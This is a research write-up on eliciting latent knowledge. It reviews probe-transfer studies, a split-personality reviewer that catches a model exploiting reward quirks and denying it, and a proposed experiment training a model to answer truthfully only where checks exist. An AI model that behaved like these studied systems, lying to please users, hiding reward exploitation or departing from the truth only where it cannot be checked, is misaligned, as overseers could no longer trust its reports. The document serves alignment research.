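The main weakness of the comparison with V is that Bob gets even easy questions wrong, so anyone who checked a few of his sums would notice, whereas V passes every check. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their models use a truthful process for Alice and an untruthful one for Bob, but a model might instead always use a single process that departs from the truth only where nobody can check. They left that case to future work.

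### From formal statements to facts

A proof checker can check only formal statements, so a reporter trained on its verdicts also has to work on ordinary facts. Poulis and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training probes on one-step sums and applying them to statements about cities. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.96 on average, and 1.0 when the prompt began by asking whether the statement was correct. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without such a question but scored 0.96 with one.

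Harder items were a bigger obstacle than a new subject. Probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities were in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the probe trained on the easier lists didn't pick up. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported a better result on harder questions: probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on the exam itself.

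In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of truth: logical, definitional, empirical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, which is encouraging for training on logic alone. The same probes failed on lies told to please a user, with scores falling to around 0.55. In these examples, the model changed its answer to a science or mathematics question after a user who claimed expertise endorsed a different answer.

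In these cases, what a person believes differs from what the model originally answered, as with the faked picture of the diamond. The probes' near-perfect scores on logical statements did not predict a score so close to chance here, but that score doesn't show that the probes had switched to following the user. Training on all the kinds of example together restored good performance, but it required labelled examples of the lies, and verified labels include nothing equivalent.

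After removing the directions that track truth in every domain, Ying and colleagues also found directions that track truth in one domain and are nearly useless in the others. A reporter trained only on formal statements could rely partly on such a direction without losing accuracy in training.

Contrary evidence comes from probes that predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct, instead of judging a statement in the prompt. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained such probes on seven sets of questions and found that those for mathematics and those for factual recall didn't transfer to each other. Most pairs of probes pointed in very different directions, and training on a mixture of the other tasks didn't solve the problem.

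Other studies found similar results. A probe in *No Answer Needed* (2025), trained on trivia, transferred to other question sets but stayed near chance on mathematics problems no matter how many examples it was trained on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations during step-by-step reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.55 to 0.60 when moved from arithmetic to other kinds of reasoning, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 when moved between those other kinds.

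A reporter trained on verified labels for a model's own attempts might learn which problems look hard rather than which answers are correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that, in mathematics, one model's activations predict another model's mistakes about as well as that model's own activations do, and better on one dataset. On factual questions, a model's own activations were better predictors. Labelling statements, such as "83 × 97 = 8,051", seems safer than labelling attempts.

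Narrow training sets carry a similar risk. Canavan and colleagues used an easy-to-hard probe trained on "larger than" statements. An earlier probe trained on such statements had failed on "smaller than" ones. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a wording-only classifier scored 0.00 on that test, so the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model had done hardly better than a classifier with no access to the model.

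Even the best transfer scores don't separate T from V. People know that Paris is in France, so V gives the right answers about cities too. A reporter that had learned V from one-step sums would also have scored 0.96 or better.

### Reporting what outsiders can't see

A different kind of reporter has passed a test in which outsiders lacked the relevant facts. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a component to a language model that stays off while the model answers and switches on to review the answer. They trained the component on examples of misbehavior, such as flattery and made-up statistics, using reviews written by a separate grading model that had information an outside reviewer would lack.

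The test used a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit quirks of its reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. The quirks were invented, so nobody could know about them from general knowledge. The new component flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and cleared 95.3% of the unaffected ones. An ordinary version of the same base model, reading the same answers, flagged only 46.1% of the affected ones. Removing every training topic related to exploiting rewards left the overall accuracy at 96%.

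A reporter that simulated an uninformed outsider should have missed about half of the affected answers, so this result is strong evidence against H. It is weaker evidence against a reporter that simulates someone better informed. The component learned from a grader with inside information, and a reporter simulating a grader who knew about the quirks would flag the same answers as an honest reporter. The quirks are also easy to describe, but a plan that no person could have devised might not be. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost.

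### Why none of these rivals is V

V is right wherever a check exists, but none of the rivals in these experiments is.

| Study | Rival to truth | Where a check would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canavan and colleagues | A professor's opinion | On half of the mathematics problems |
| Wen and colleagues | Annotators' guesses about authors | On about 40% of the pairs |
| Mallen and colleagues | Bob's answers | On easy questions as well as hard ones |
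| Ying and colleagues | A user's stated belief | On questions with known answers |
| Dietz and colleagues | An outsider's review | On training examples with hidden misbehavior |

The model that Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* comes closest to a reporter that says what a person would conclude. It answers questions that a weaker overseer would get right, but on other questions it withholds its answer instead of giving a person's mistaken one.

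*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the contrast between a direct translator and a human simulator. Its method trains the model under oversight of varying quality and gives it information about that quality. The goal is to later get answers fit for an ideal evaluator. This resembles the proposal to tag each label with the judge who gave it, and it faces the same objection from ARC, that the model might only learn to predict the labelling process.

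### The missing experiment

Researchers could build a model that behaves like V using much the same tools used to build the quirky models. They would need a subject in which they know every answer, and would treat only part of it as checkable. For example, a simple checker might accept only sums with numbers below 1,000. The model would learn to give the checker's verdict on small sums and Bob's error on larger ones.

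| Statement | Checkable? | True? | Answer the model learns to give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 + 15 = 52 | Yes | Yes | True |
| 37 + 15 = 62 | Yes | No | False |
| 4,200 + 1,300 = 5,500 | No | Yes | False |
| 4,200 + 1,300 = 6,500 | No | No | True |

No name in the prompt would mark the change. The model would have to recognize from the sum itself whether a check exists, as V does. The experiment would then have four steps:

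1. Confirm that the model still represents the truth about large sums, by training a probe on their true labels. Confirm in the same way that a probe can read the erroneous answers. If either probe fails, there is no contest to observe.
2. Train reporters on small sums only. These should include linear probes, fine-tuned reporters, and features that a label-free search finds and verified labels then select.
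3. Choose the layer and all other settings using small sums only, since people in the real situation would have nothing else.
4. Test the reporters on large sums where the truth and the trained answer differ, using true labels that nobody has used to train or choose a reporter.

On those test items, a reporter has an AUROC near 1 if it learned the truth, near 0 if it learned V, and near 0.5 if it learned neither. A reporter that guesses on 400 items will usually get between 180 and 220 right, so a clear tendency to match either the truth or V would be easy to see.

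A control model should learn to answer truthfully on both small and large sums. If reporters fail on the control model too, the cause is poor transfer to harder items, as with the five-city lists. A second version could use sums as the checkable items and facts about cities as the uncheckable ones, which is closer to training a reporter on theorems and then asking it about diamonds.

How the model acquires V also matters. Light fine-tuning leaves most of a pretrained model unchanged, including any truth feature. Updating all the weights of the quirky models lowered the average share of the gap recovered only from 56% to 53%, but this training was still brief, and the model had already learned a great deal about the world. A stronger test would use reinforcement learning, with the checker grading small sums and a simulated person grading large ones.

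*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally describes the two kinds of grader. A grader who can see the truth rewards the correct answer. When the truth is hidden, the best a grader can do is reward the answer that seems most probable from what it can see, which may be far from rewarding honesty. In the proposed experiment, the grading would change from one kind to the other at 1,000.

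The views discussed so far make different predictions:

| View | Prediction for large sums |
| --- | --- |
| Verified labels leave T and V tied | Extra small-sum labels don't favor the truth, and the outcome varies with the method and layer |
| A few labels are enough | Linear probes score near 1, with 20 well-chosen labels doing almost as well as thousands |
| Better labels produce a better simulated human | Raising the checker's limit corrects the newly checkable sums, while reporters may still repeat the error above the new limit |
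| A cost on complexity can break the tie | Reporters move from the truth to V as the truth becomes harder to translate or the human error becomes simpler |
| The simulated human would admit ignorance | If the model learns "can't tell" for large sums, a reporter that learns V gives scores near the middle |

The prediction about better labels is weaker than the others because ARC argued only about what could happen. To test the prediction about complexity, researchers could replace Bob's one-line error with a complicated one, which raises h in the earlier comparison of a, b, h and s. Bob's error is much simpler than a real person's beliefs, so a win for V with that error alone might not carry over to a realistic human simulator.

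If reporters scored near 1 after light fine-tuning but their scores fell steadily as the two-grader training continued, the early success would probably reflect a truth feature left over from pretraining. Researchers could check this by repeating step 1 at each stage of training. If the probe trained on true labels for large sums still scored well while the other reporters fell toward 0, the model would still represent the true answers, but the reporters would have switched from tracking the truth to tracking V.
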